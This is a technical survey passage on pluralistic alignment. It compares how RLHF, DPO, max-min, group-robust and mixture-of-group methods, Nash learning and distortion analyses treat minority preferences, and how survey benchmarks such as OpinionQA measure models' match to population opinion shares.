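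The language-model experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. One test had ten questions about favourite colours, ten possible answers and 1,000 simulated rankings. The other two used 52,000 general instructions. In both, GPT-4.1 answered each instruction twice, once for each of two imagined audiences. In the expertise test, 80% of the simulated raters wanted text for primary-school children and 20% wanted text for doctoral students. In the style test, 80% wanted a friendly reply and 20% an unfriendly one. Win rates compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning.

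| Test | Measure | s = 0 | s = 0.0001 | s = 0.01 | s = 1 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Win rate | 61.6% | 68.8% | 69.6% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| Colours | Proportionality | 0.088 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.0003 | 0.0000 |
| Expertise | Win rate | 76.1% | 76.1% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 77.0% |
| Expertise | Proportionality | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Style | Win rate | 84.0% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 85.3% | 84.8% |
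| Style | Proportionality | 0.501 | 0.420 | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.379 |

At s = 0, the method beat DPO on proportionality in all three tests, but its advantage in the expertise test was tiny. If the minority was the group that got less than its proportional share, it got 2.9% of the responses with the method and 2.6% with DPO. At s = 1, the method did slightly worse than DPO in the expertise and style tests.

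The absolute scores are also poor. Choosing among ten colours at random would score at least 0.10, even if everyone had the same favourite, but the best trained model scored 0.088. In the expertise and style tests, an even split between the two kinds of response would score 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, higher than every result in the table.

The formula cannot explain the colour results, which Kim and colleagues describe as a clear trade-off controlled by s. Setting s to 0.0001 changes the odds between two answers by at most 0.01%, yet the score fell from 0.088 to 0.024. Setting s to 1 changes the odds by a factor of at most 2.7, yet the score fell about 300-fold. Most of these drops must come from approximations in the training loss or differences between runs. These effects are large enough to cast doubt on the smaller differences from DPO too.

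DPO's results in the expertise and style tests are also far from its theoretical optimum. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 that Kim and colleagues used, the optimal policy would give almost no probability to the responses the minority prefers. The proportionality scores imply that, after a single pass through the data, the trained policy gave them a few per cent.

### A reward model for each point of view

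*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward with an ensemble of trained reward models, each with a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that score one response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For the 80/20 question, a model that scores A higher could have a weight of 0.8 and a model that scores B higher a weight of 0.2.

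A developer then trains a separate policy on each reward and, for each request, picks one at random with probabilities given by the weights. A small β makes a single pooled policy collapse onto the majority's answer, but it is useful here because each policy should consistently give the answer with the highest reward under its own reward function. The weights determine how often each of these answers appears.

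Calibration is not enough to recover people's first choices, though. Suppose votes split 50/50 on every pair of three answers, a, b and c. An ensemble with one reward for the ranking abc and another for cba is calibrated, and so is an ensemble with all six rankings. The first would answer a half the time, c half the time and never b, while the second would give each answer a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues accept this and aim for any calibrated ensemble, since infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same votes.

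A small ensemble can come fairly close to calibration. Copying the preferences of k randomly chosen people gives an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k). With eight people, that is about 0.03, or a typical error of 18 percentage points on an evenly divided question. But anonymous data do not reveal any individual's full preferences, and finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for one prompt with known vote shares. Halpern and colleagues therefore add reward models one at a time, fitting each to the error that remains after the earlier ones.

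They also show how to remove rewards that disagree unusually often with the population while keeping the ensemble nearly calibrated. This could protect users from extreme views, but it could also exclude the whole of a small minority, because the theorem allows the developer to discard, for instance, the most unusual 10% of the weight.

The experiments used four datasets with several labels per pair. People labeled three of them, and ten existing reward models labeled the fourth. Ensembles of only two to four models, built from Llama-3-8B, matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single reward that always favors one response could. This is a low bar, because such a reward predicts a 100/0 split even when the votes are split 80/20. The comparison leaves out a single Bradley–Terry model whose reward gaps are read as probabilities, which can represent an 80/20 split.

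Halpern and colleagues did not train the separate policies either, but had each reward model choose the best of 100 responses. The models often chose differently, but in the published examples the responses differ mostly in tone and emphasis. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, all five reward models chose cautious, neutral answers. The ensemble may therefore have captured differences in writing style rather than in opinion.

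### Mistakes, indifference and disagreement

The analysis so far assumes that every label records a real preference. If everyone prefers A but 20% of labels are mistakes, the data again look like a real 80/20 split. A policy that matches this split gives the worse answer, B, 20% of the time. The optimal policy under a weak KL penalty almost never gives B, because it puts nearly all its probability on A.

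Mixtures of the two are possible as well. If a fraction q of people prefer A and each label is wrong with probability e, A's share of the labels is

q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e.

If 80% of raters choose one response over another, their real preferences may be split 80/20 with no mistakes, split 87.5/12.5 with 10% mistakes, or unanimous with 20% mistakes. The 37% disagreement rate that Slocum and colleagues cite for the HH-RLHF dataset is ambiguous in the same way. Two raters would disagree that often if opinion split about 75/25 on every pair, or if everyone had the same preferences but each mislabelled about a quarter of the pairs.

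Indifference can produce the same numbers. If 60% of people prefer A, and the other 40% have no preference and pick at random when forced to choose, A again gets 80% of the labels, even though nobody prefers B. As *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out, a forced choice records decisive and undecided answers identically, although they may deserve different moral weight.

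*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that no improvement in the estimator can separate such cases when the data are anonymous two-way choices, so developers need other data. The table shows what they would find if they asked some people the same question twice, assuming that mistakes and random choices are independent each time.

| What lies behind the 80/20 labels | Two people agree | One person repeats the same answer | "No preference", if offered |
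|---|---|---|---|
| 80% prefer A, 20% prefer B | 68% | 100% | 0% |
| All prefer A, 20% of labels are mistakes | 68% | 68% | 0% |
| 60% prefer A, 40% are indifferent | 68% | 80% | 40% |

Repeat labels from the same person can help separate real differences between people from mistakes, but more labels from new people cannot, because the first column is the same in every row. A simple measure of these differences is the chance that one person chooses A twice, minus the square of A's overall share. With a real split, this is 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16. If everyone prefers A and makes independent mistakes, it is 0.64 − 0.64 = 0.

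Shirali and colleagues use the same calculation to estimate how much rewards vary between people, and they prove that standard estimators cannot do this consistently from anonymous labels. They train a model on pairs of different comparisons by the same person, then use it to predict how a repeated question would turn out, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. The data only have to include a code that links each labeller's answers, which is far less intrusive than a record of age or politics.

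Repeat labels can make mistakes look like firm preferences, because people may remember their first answer and repeat it. Labellers can also be consistently wrong, as when a fluent but false answer fools the same 20% of them every time. Knowing who the labellers are may help here, for example if experts almost never choose that answer, but on a factual question, checking the fact is simpler.

Common practice discards much of this information. Halpern and colleagues note that alignment datasets typically reduce several people's votes on a pair to a single majority label. They also left out the ties that labellers recorded in MultiPref, one of the datasets they used, because their method needs a preference in one direction.

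### Which questions call for matching

Even with perfect data on preferences, we would still have to decide when a policy should reproduce them. It needs to match them when simulating a survey, but not when answering a question with a single correct answer. Matching can also suit tasks where variety is valuable in itself, such as suggesting names or story ideas.

A user who asks a matched model one political or moral question sees one randomly chosen opinion, which does not show how the population divides. This makes such questions harder to handle, even though a matched model would seem most representative on them because groups differ most there. Halpern and colleagues suggest that on highly contested or sensitive issues a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than a calibrated mixture, though they warn that apparently neutral answers can be biased too. Shirali and colleagues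 go further. They see a trained policy as a tool for making decisions and say that nobody should use it to represent a population's collective preferences, even if the estimates behind it are sound.

Neither approach works well in the Pell Grant example. A policy that always follows the majority never mentions the grant. A policy that matches the 80/20 vote mentions it to a random fifth of users, so four out of five low-income students still do not hear about it. Asking about family income, or adding a sentence about the grant to every answer, would serve them better.

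## Objectives for the worst-off group, for mixtures of groups and for Nash equilibria

Ordinary RLHF maximises one reward for everybody. Some researchers have given each group its own reward, and others have dropped the reward and trained policies to win head-to-head comparisons. Under a pooled reward, a weak KL penalty lets the policy lose almost all of a minority's preferences. The loss is much smaller in some of these other schemes.

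To compare them, suppose that everyone in an 80% group prefers A and everyone in a 20% group prefers B, but one label in ten is a mistake. A reward model fitted to one group's labels gives that group's favourite a reward ln 9 ≈ 2.197 higher than the other answer's. A is the preferred answer in 74% of the pooled labels. If the reference policy chooses A and B equally often and β = 0.1, the policy trained on the pooled reward answers A 99.997% of the time.

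### Raising the lowest group's reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, borrow the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which judges a policy by how well its worst-off group does. Writing r_u for the reward model of group u, they

maximise [the smallest value over groups u of Σ π(y) r_u(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In each round of training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and takes a reinforcement-learning step to increase that group's reward minus the KL penalty.

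In the example, let each group's less-liked answer have a reward of 0. The large group's average reward is then 2.197 π(A) and the small group's is 2.197 π(B), so the lower of the two averages is highest at 50/50. With an even reference policy, the KL penalty is also smallest at 50/50, so that split is optimal for any β. The objective gives each group an equal say regardless of its size, so even a group of one person in a thousand would get its preferred answer half the time.

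With a 90/10 reference policy, the penalty pulls towards A. *MPO* (2025) points out that the max–min objective is equivalent to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, with the weights chosen to make the total as low as possible. To reach 50/50 from 90/10, the weighted reward has to favour B by β ln 9. At β = 0.1, weights of 45% for the large group and 55% for the small one are enough. At β = 1 the small group needs all the weight, and above that the reference policy keeps the optimum tilted towards A, with a 75/25 split at β = 2. A small β therefore helps here, but fixed weights of 80% and 20% would not give 80/20 answers. The weighted gap would be 0.6 × 2.197 = 1.318, so at β = 0.1 with an even reference policy, A would appear 99.9998% of the time.

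To compare rewards across groups, a developer has to set a zero point for each group, but the preference comparisons provide no basis for choosing it. Adding 1 to both of the small group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it makes that group look better off. At β = 0.1 with an even reference, this moves the optimum from 50/50 to 73/27.

Max–min can also produce a policy that mostly chooses an answer that is nobody's favourite. At small β, this happens if a third answer gives each group more than half the reward its favourite gives. This may be a sensible compromise, and it is probably what happened in Chakraborty and colleagues' first experiment. They trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. With a single reward, the reviews were positive but long, while max–min training made them positive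 and short. Each group was indifferent to what the other wanted, so the experiment does not test what happens when groups want opposite things.

The paper also includes what it calls an impossibility theorem, which puts a lower bound on how much worse the policy trained on the pooled reward is for a given group than that group's best policy. The bound grows as the group gets smaller or its preferences become more distinctive. "Impossibility" is a strong word, because any policy that answers every group the same way has the same difficulty. In the two-answer example, the 50/50 policy gives each group only half of its possible reward.

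A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and had GPT-4 simulate the labellers. As the ratio of majority to minority labellers rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, worse than guessing. The next table covers three pairs of opposed preferences. It gives each trained model's win rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-4 using each group's preferences.

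| Training | Pair 1 (majority / minority) | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max–min | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

The minority does better under max–min in all three pairs, but the test had only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 7 points. Chakraborty and colleagues also appear to have trained the max–min reward models on equal numbers from each group. The 1:1 row is therefore the fairer comparison, and the advantage in that row is mostly small.

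### The worst-group version of DPO

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply a similar idea to DPO. They compute the DPO loss separately for each group and minimise the largest. During training, a group's weight grows exponentially with its accumulated loss, so the updates concentrate on the groups the model fits worst. The method is also abbreviated GRPO, but it is unrelated to the Group Relative Policy Optimization of earlier sections.

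Ramesh and colleagues also put the group's name in the prompt, which changes the problem more than the worst-case loss does. A policy given the group's name can answer A to one group and B to the other, so the groups no longer compete for the same probability. They prove that the robust KL-penalised objective then has the same optimum as the ordinary one. The robust objective matters only because real models share parameters between groups and learn some groups' preferences more easily than others'.

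If the prompt didn't name the group, the worst-group DPO loss would behave differently from max–min. In the two-answer example, the larger of the two groups' losses is smallest when the implied reward gap between the answers is zero. In DPO, a zero gap keeps the answers at the reference policy's ratio, so a 90/10 reference would stay at 90/10 instead of moving to 50/50. The DPO loss measures how well an implied reward predicts a group's labels, not how often the group gets the answer it wants.

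The main experiment trained Gemma-2B on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It used identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. This loss pulls the log-ratio between the preferred and rejected answers, measured relative to the reference policy, towards 1/(2β). The robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the worst-off country, and its losses varied less between countries.

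Ramesh and colleagues describe the goal as matching each country's distribution of answers, but their training data could not have achieved this. In every pair, the preferred answer was the country's most popular option and the rejected one was picked at random from the others. A country where 40% chose the top option therefore produced the same kind of label as one where 95% did. Accuracy was also measured only by whether the model ranked the top option higher. The experiment is evidence that worst-group training evens out how well a model learns each country's most popular answer, but it doesn't test whether the model reproduces the answers of minorities within each country.

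### One policy for each group

A mixture can be proportional. The developer trains a separate policy π_u on each group's reward, or one policy that takes the group as an input, then draws a group at random for each request with probability equal to its population share w_u. Overall, the answers have the distribution

π(y) = Σ w_u π_u(y), where π_u(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r_u(y)/β).

Averaging comes after the exponential here, whereas under a pooled reward it comes before, so changing β has the opposite effect. The table gives A's share in the running example, where 80% of people prefer A.

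| β | Reference policy (A/B) | Pooled reward | Mixture of two group policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50/50 | 74% | 74% |
| 1 | 90/10 | 96% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 50/50 | 89% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 90/10 | 98.6% | 82% |
| 0.1 | 50/50 | 99.997% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 90/10 | 99.9997% | 80% |

At β = 0.1 each group's policy nearly always gives that group's favourite, and the random draw restores the 80/20 split. The small β also removes the effect of the 10% mistaken labels and almost all of the reference policy's bias. Even if the reference policy gave B once in a million answers, the small group's policy would answer B 99.97% of the time. None of the penalties in the earlier sections could do this for a view that the reference policy rarely expresses.

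This increases overoptimisation. The small group's reward model is trained on only a fifth of the comparisons, and the penalty that best preserves the proportions protects least against that model's errors.

The calculation also assumes that people within a group agree. Suppose instead that the labels contained no mistakes and 10% of each group really preferred the other answer. The comparisons would be the same, but the true split would be 74/26, while the mixture at β = 0.1 would still answer 80/20. A small β suppresses the minority preference within each group, just as it suppresses the minority preference in the whole population under a pooled reward.

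Finer groups reduce this problem but need more data. If 100 people answer a question that splits 80/20, the standard error of the estimated share is 4 percentage points. Dividing them into 16 groups by age, sex and education leaves about six people per group and raises the standard error within each group to 16 points. Wu and Bodhwani add that the mixture formula holds only if every person belongs to exactly one group. Age groups, sexes and cities overlap, so adding them up by their shares would count a 30-year-old woman from Lagos three times. Wu and Bodhwani regard demographic labels as useful for defining and auditing a reference population, but not as a guide to what any member believes.

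### Mixing opinions instead of people

Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, avoid assigning people to groups by mixing over opinions. In their method, Group Distributional Preference Optimization, the model first writes a marker for an opinion b, such as "very bad job", and then a response that argues for it:

π(y) = Σ p(b) p(y | b), summed over the possible opinions.

Training minimizes the sum of two losses. A calibration loss includes the KL divergence between the model's distribution over opinion markers and the shares found in a survey. A DPO loss trains the model to prefer responses that fit the chosen opinion over responses that fit another. β appears only in the DPO loss, so it sharpens the choice of response once the model has picked an opinion but has no direct effect on how often the model picks each opinion.

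For each country in a multinational survey, Yao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to turn the questions into short dialogues, with preferred opinions in the same proportions as the country's answers. They then measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's opinion shares and the survey's, where zero is a perfect match.

| Model and country | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
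| GPT-2 Large, United States | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| GPT-2 Large, Pakistan | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| GPT-2 Large, South Africa | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| Pythia-2.8B, United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-2.8B, Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| Pythia-2.8B, South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

If the distance uses natural logarithms, 0.068 is about the distance between an 80/20 split and a 72/28 split, and always giving the majority's answer to an 80/20 question scores 0.27. DPO did worse than that in every row, and its distance from the survey rose quickly early in training. Yao and colleagues attribute this to conflicting pairs whose losses cancel. But the DPO optimum already exaggerates majorities when β is small, so cancellation may not be needed to explain the result.

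Fine-tuning alone did far better than DPO, because imitating examples that occur in the right proportions already teaches them. The further gain came from the calibration loss, which narrowed the gap considerably when Yao and colleagues trained with each loss on its own, while the DPO loss did not help. The method also came closest to the real distribution of ratings in a test with Amazon film reviews, where opinions were scores from 1 to 5.

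This is population matching in the strict sense, since a survey supplies the target and a separate loss enforces it. The method requires knowing the opinions and their shares in advance. Yao and colleagues note that many preference datasets do not state an opinion for each response, and suggest using software that detects a text's stance. The method also requires a separate model for each group.

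### Inferring the groups from people's choices

Developers often have no group labels. Kim and colleagues object that most methods for representing groups need them, so their own method uses anonymous votes. Another option is to infer the groups from each labeller's choices.

Chakraborty and colleagues do this with an expectation–maximisation algorithm. It starts with several reward models, assigns each labeller to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned labellers, and repeats the assignment and retraining. In a test with 60 simulated labellers in two groups, the algorithm sorted everyone correctly within four rounds. However, the groups had sharply different instructions, and the researchers set the number of groups to two in advance.

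The data must include more than one comparison per person and show which comparisons came from the same person. With only one each, the algorithm in the running example would put everyone who chose A in one group, including those who chose it by mistake, and estimate shares of 74/26. With three equivalent questions per person, most people's other answers would outweigh their mistakes, and the estimate would improve to 78/22.

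Variational Preference Learning replaces the fixed list of groups with a short vector of numbers for each user. An encoder network produces the vector from a few of the user's comparisons, and a reward model takes it as an extra input. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (ICLR 2026) reports that this can fail through posterior collapse, a known problem with such encoders. When each user supplies few comparisons and the reward model is flexible enough to fit the data without the vector, it may learn to ignore the vector. The result is a single pooled reward, and a small β then removes minority preferences from the policy, as before.

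The paper's remedy is to add an artificial user for every real one, with all the choices reversed, and train the encoder to give the two users mirrored vectors. This reduced collapse and improved predictions of users' choices. Even with a good model of individuals, a developer who wants proportional answers still has to estimate how common each kind of user is.

### Policies that compete on win rates

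*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) replaces the reward model with a model that predicts the chance that a random person prefers one response to another. It treats training as a game between two policies, where each policy's payoff is the chance that a person prefers its response to the other's. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can gain by changing on its own. Unlike a reward model, the preference model can represent cycles in which a majority prefers a to b, b to c and c to a.

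With two answers, let a fraction p of people prefer A. A policy that answers A with probability x, against one that answers A with probability x′, wins with probability

½ + (x − x′)(p − ½).

If p is above ½, this increases with x up to x = 1. With a 51/49 split, the equilibrium policy answers A every time, as does the policy from RLHF that maximises reward without a penalty. Kim and colleagues use a near-tie like this to argue that both methods are too sensitive, because moving 2% of people from one side to the other flips the policy completely.

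*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* also defines a game with a KL penalty on each player and proves that its equilibrium is unique. Each player then solves an ordinary KL-penalised problem in which a response's reward is its chance of beating the opponent. The equilibrium therefore satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y over π)/β),

and for two answers the log-odds of A are the reference policy's log-odds plus (p − ½)/β. The same formula describes the IPO optimum for two answers. RLHF has ln [p/(1 − p)] in place of p − ½. The table compares the two, with an even reference policy and accurate labels.

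| People who prefer A | RLHF, β = 0.1 | Nash learning, β = 0.1 | Nash learning, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 59.9% | 52.5% | 51.0% |
| 60% | 98.3% | 73.1% | 59.9% |
| 80% | 99.9999% | 95.3% | 76.9% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 99.3% | 87.7% |

The last column is close to the population's split, except on lopsided questions. Near an even split, ln [p/(1 − p)] is about 4(p − ½), so β = 0.25 roughly corrects for the difference in scale between the two. The approximation also works with three answers. If the Plackett–Luce model gives them shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the equilibrium gives 49%, 30% and 21%. But this again requires an even reference policy. With a 90/10 reference, the equilibrium for the 80/20 population is about 97/3.

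Finding the equilibrium is also difficult. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* trains the policy against a blend of itself and the initial model, and tests this on text summaries. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that simple self-play, in which a policy trains against its current self, is equivalent to an online form of IPO and may be unstable. It adds a term to stabilize the updates.

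### Whether a different payoff could match preferences

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) ask whether the game without a penalty could match people's preferences if the payoff were some function Ψ of the win rate instead of the win rate itself. The equilibrium picks the Condorcet winner whenever one exists if and only if Ψ is at least as high for a majority win as for a tie, and lower for a minority result than for a tie. Almost any reasonable payoff meets this condition, including one from a badly calibrated preference model that still gets the majorities right.

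When there is no Condorcet winner, the ordinary game produces a mixture of answers, which Shi and colleagues count as a partial success for diversity. The proportions can still be wrong. Suppose 40% of people rank three answers a, b, c, 35% rank them b, c, a, and 25% rank them c, a, b. Majorities then form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives a 50%, b 20% and c 30%. More people rank b first than c, yet b gets a smaller share. An answer's share at equilibrium depends on the size of the majority between the other two.

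The main negative result is that no smooth, learnable payoff guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to the preference-matching policy, even if the Bradley–Terry model describes people perfectly. In the two-answer game, such a payoff would have to be strange, because the equilibrium mixes A and B only if wins and losses both score below a tie or both score above it. The smooth payoff Ψ(t) = −(1 − t)(t − ½)² gives the right split for any two answers, but it penalises a policy for winning and fails with three answers.

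The theorem concerns games without a KL penalty, and Shi and colleagues leave penalised games for later work. The theorem doesn't rule out the approximate matches in the table above, which come from the penalty, not the payoff.

### Average welfare under RLHF and Nash learning

Nash learning is usually defended on grounds other than matching. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares methods by how much average welfare they can lose. It assumes that each user assigns every answer a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by a Bradley–Terry model of those utilities. If one answer is worth 1 to a user and the other 0, the user picks the better one with probability σ(γ), where γ is the same for all users. The policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, which for both methods is equivalent to a KL penalty of some strength.

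A method's distortion is the best average utility that any policy within the limit could reach, divided by what the method reaches with unlimited comparisons, in the worst case over populations. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(γ/2) · (1 + e^−γ) / (1 − e^−γ).

This is 1.16 when users choose their favourite 80% of the time in the all-or-nothing case, 2.5 at γ = 5 and 5 at γ = 10. The loss arises because comparisons hide how much people care. At γ = 5, suppose 2.5% of people get a utility of 1 from answer a and 0 from the others, while everyone else gets 0 from a and 0.01 from every other answer. All pairwise votes split about 50/50, so the data don't distinguish a from the other answers, even though its average utility is 2.5 times as high as any other answer's.

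Nash learning achieves this bound exactly, for any reference policy and any KL limit. The proof compares the equilibrium policy with the best policy within the limit. Because the equilibrium policy wins at least half of their comparisons, its average utility cannot be much lower. The proof assumes only that the set of allowed policies is closed and convex, so it also covers limits on the chi-squared divergence.

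Without a KL limit, RLHF has a distortion of at least about γ when γ is large, and at most the square of the bound above. With a KL limit, its distortion can grow exponentially in γ. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which labellers see answer c constantly but the reference policy almost never produces it, so the trained policy can effectively produce only a or b. The rewards for a and b depend mainly on how often labellers prefer each to c. Suppose γ = 10 and nearly everyone gets a utility of 0.1 from a, 0 from b and 1 from c, while one person in 5,000 gets 1 from b and 0 from a and c. Those few people are enough to give b a higher reward than a, although a's average utility is about 500 times as high.

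This case is extreme, because with these numbers b scores higher only if c makes up more than 99.99% of the responses that people compare. In practice, the compared responses usually come from models close to the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses follow the same distribution as the reference policy. The result is better read as a warning about comparison data from other sources than as an estimate of typical losses.

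Low distortion is also a different aim from giving each group its share. If everyone in the 80/20 population cares equally strongly, average utility is highest when the policy always answers A. Nash learning produces that policy when the KL limit allows it, and its welfare guarantee does not protect the 20%.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to groups, which may overlap. Its policy takes a user's group memberships as input. As the data grow, the policy achieves Gölz and colleagues' bound within every named group at once, using one comparison per user. Knowing a user's group can greatly increase utility. If two equally common types of user want opposite answers, every policy that ignores type has an average utility of ½, while a policy that gives each type its preferred answer has an average utility of 1.

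Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person and a KL limit that kept any coffee's probability below about 73%. For the worst-off of six overlapping groups, the average distortion was 1.08 with the group-aware policy, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 with an untrained policy that chose among the coffees at random. Nash learning raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than random choice did. The groups were picked partly because their tastes differed from the average, which favours a group-aware method. Grouping people by a demographic label that is only weakly related to their tastes would help much less.

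## How closely trained models reproduce the views of groups

A direct way to measure population matching is to ask a trained model a survey question and compare how often it chooses each answer with how often people did. Researchers have found large gaps this way since 2023. It is harder to tell how much of a gap comes from the KL penalty, because post-training also changes many other things.

### Measuring agreement

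Most studies take multiple-choice questions from large surveys. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built the OpinionQA benchmark from 1,498 Pew Research Center questions, with answer shares for the US public and for 60 groups within it. A second benchmark, GlobalOpinionQA, covers 131 countries in the same way. To compare a model's shares with people's, researchers mostly use one of these distances:

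- Total variation is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other.
- The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which some papers report instead.
- The Wasserstein distance measures how far answers would have to move along an ordered scale. Dividing it by the length of the scale gives a number between 0 and 1.

Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because, unlike the other two distances, it accounts for the closeness in meaning between answers such as "a great deal" and "a fair amount".

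*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) includes a Pew question about what priority the US government should give to increasing education spending. About 54% of people called it a top priority, 34% important but not a top priority, and 8% a lower priority, while 4% said it should not be done. The table shows how far some simple models would be from these shares.

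| Model's answers | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "top priority" | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Each option a quarter of the time | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Always "should not be done" | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Whether it is worse to always give the most popular answer or to answer at random depends on the distance measure. Santurkar and colleagues report agreement as 1 minus the Wasserstein distance. On this question, a model that always gives the most popular answer would score 0.79, so a score near 0.8 is no evidence that a model reproduces a split in opinion.

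A model can also be close to a group on a single measure and still leave out a minority's answer. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group whose answers split 70/20/10 and a model whose answers split 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one in ten people chose.

The result also depends on how researchers measure the share of the model's answers that goes to each option. When the answer is a single letter, they can read its probability directly if the developer makes it available. Otherwise they can ask repeatedly and count the answers, but five samples give shares only in steps of 20 percentage points, and a sampling temperature of 0.7 turns an 80/20 split into 88/12. They can also ask the model to state what share of people would choose each option. This tests how well the model predicts people's answers, not how it answers, since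 a model that always answers A may still report correctly that 80% of people prefer A.

Free-form answers have to be grouped or rated before they can be compared. For questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as naming something other than books that people read, Jo sampled 100 answers, grouped those with similar meanings and matched the groups to the answers of 100 people. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) had a language model rate each answer on a seven-point scale between two opposing values. Some of their trained models no longer chose the option for one of the values but could still generate arguments for that value in free-form answers, so multiple-choice results may not predict how a model responds in conversation.

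### Matching the total but not the groups

Swapping two groups' answers, as in Wu and Bodhwani's earlier example, is only one way a model can match the overall split and misrepresent both groups. The next table uses the same two equally large groups, one of which chooses A 80% of the time and the other 20%. Each prompt names the group, and each model matches the overall 50/50 split.

| Model | A's share for group 1 | A's share for group 2 | Error for each group |
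|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 20% | 0 points |
| Exaggerates the difference | 100% | 0% | 20 points |
| Ignores the group | 50% | 50% | 30 points |
| Swaps the groups | 20% | 80% | 60 points |

Training a separate policy for each group with a small β would produce the second row. A general chatbot with no information about whom it is answering for cannot do better than the third row for both groups at once. Telling these models apart requires separate scores for each group.

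### Early tuned models

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, some trained only to predict text and others also tuned with human feedback. The views of all 60 groups were closer to those of the US public as a whole than any model's answers were. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with reinforcement learning, typically gave one option a probability above 0.99, and its answers to one question showed over 99% approval of Joe Biden. Its answers were close to the most common views of liberals and moderates, but not to the range of views within those groups.

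The models were then told which of 22 groups to imitate on 500 contentious questions. Most models' answers moved somewhat closer to the group's, but the groups that the models had represented worst were still represented less well than the others.

This is strong evidence that text-davinci-003 had collapsed, but it says less about why. The agreement scores with political moderates show the difficulty:

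| Model | Human feedback | Agreement with moderates |
|---|---|---|
| ada | No | 0.822 |
| davinci | No | 0.792 |
| text-davinci-001 | Yes | 0.716 |
| text-davinci-002 | Yes | 0.763 |
| text-davinci-003 | Yes | 0.705 |
| j1-grande | No | 0.810 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Yes | 0.804 |

AI21's tuned model, j1-grande-v2-beta, scored almost as well as j1-grande, so tuning with human feedback does not always cause a large drop. The small model ada scored best, but it did not improve when prompted to imitate a particular group. Its high score probably came from spreading its answers widely rather than from reproducing moderates' views accurately.

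### Later models

In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models with three surveys of US opinion, world values and attitudes to science. They also tried to correct the models' shares with a regression fitted to real survey answers. The table averages the agreement scores of the most capable model in each of five families, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2.

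| Source of the model's shares | No group in the prompt | Group in the prompt | No group, after regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer to each of five paraphrases | 64.1% | 66.4% | 84.6% |
| Five samples | 64.0% | 64.0% | 84.6% |
| Model states the shares | 80.1% | 81.1% | 85.1% |

Naming the group changed scores little, but asking the model to estimate the share of people who would give each answer raised them a lot. On US opinion questions, Claude 3.5 scored 72.5% when it gave its own answers and 91.7% when it estimated how people would answer. Much of the information a model has about disagreement evidently does not show in its own answers. The estimated shares averaged 86.3% agreement with people in Western Europe but 69.7% with people in Central Africa.

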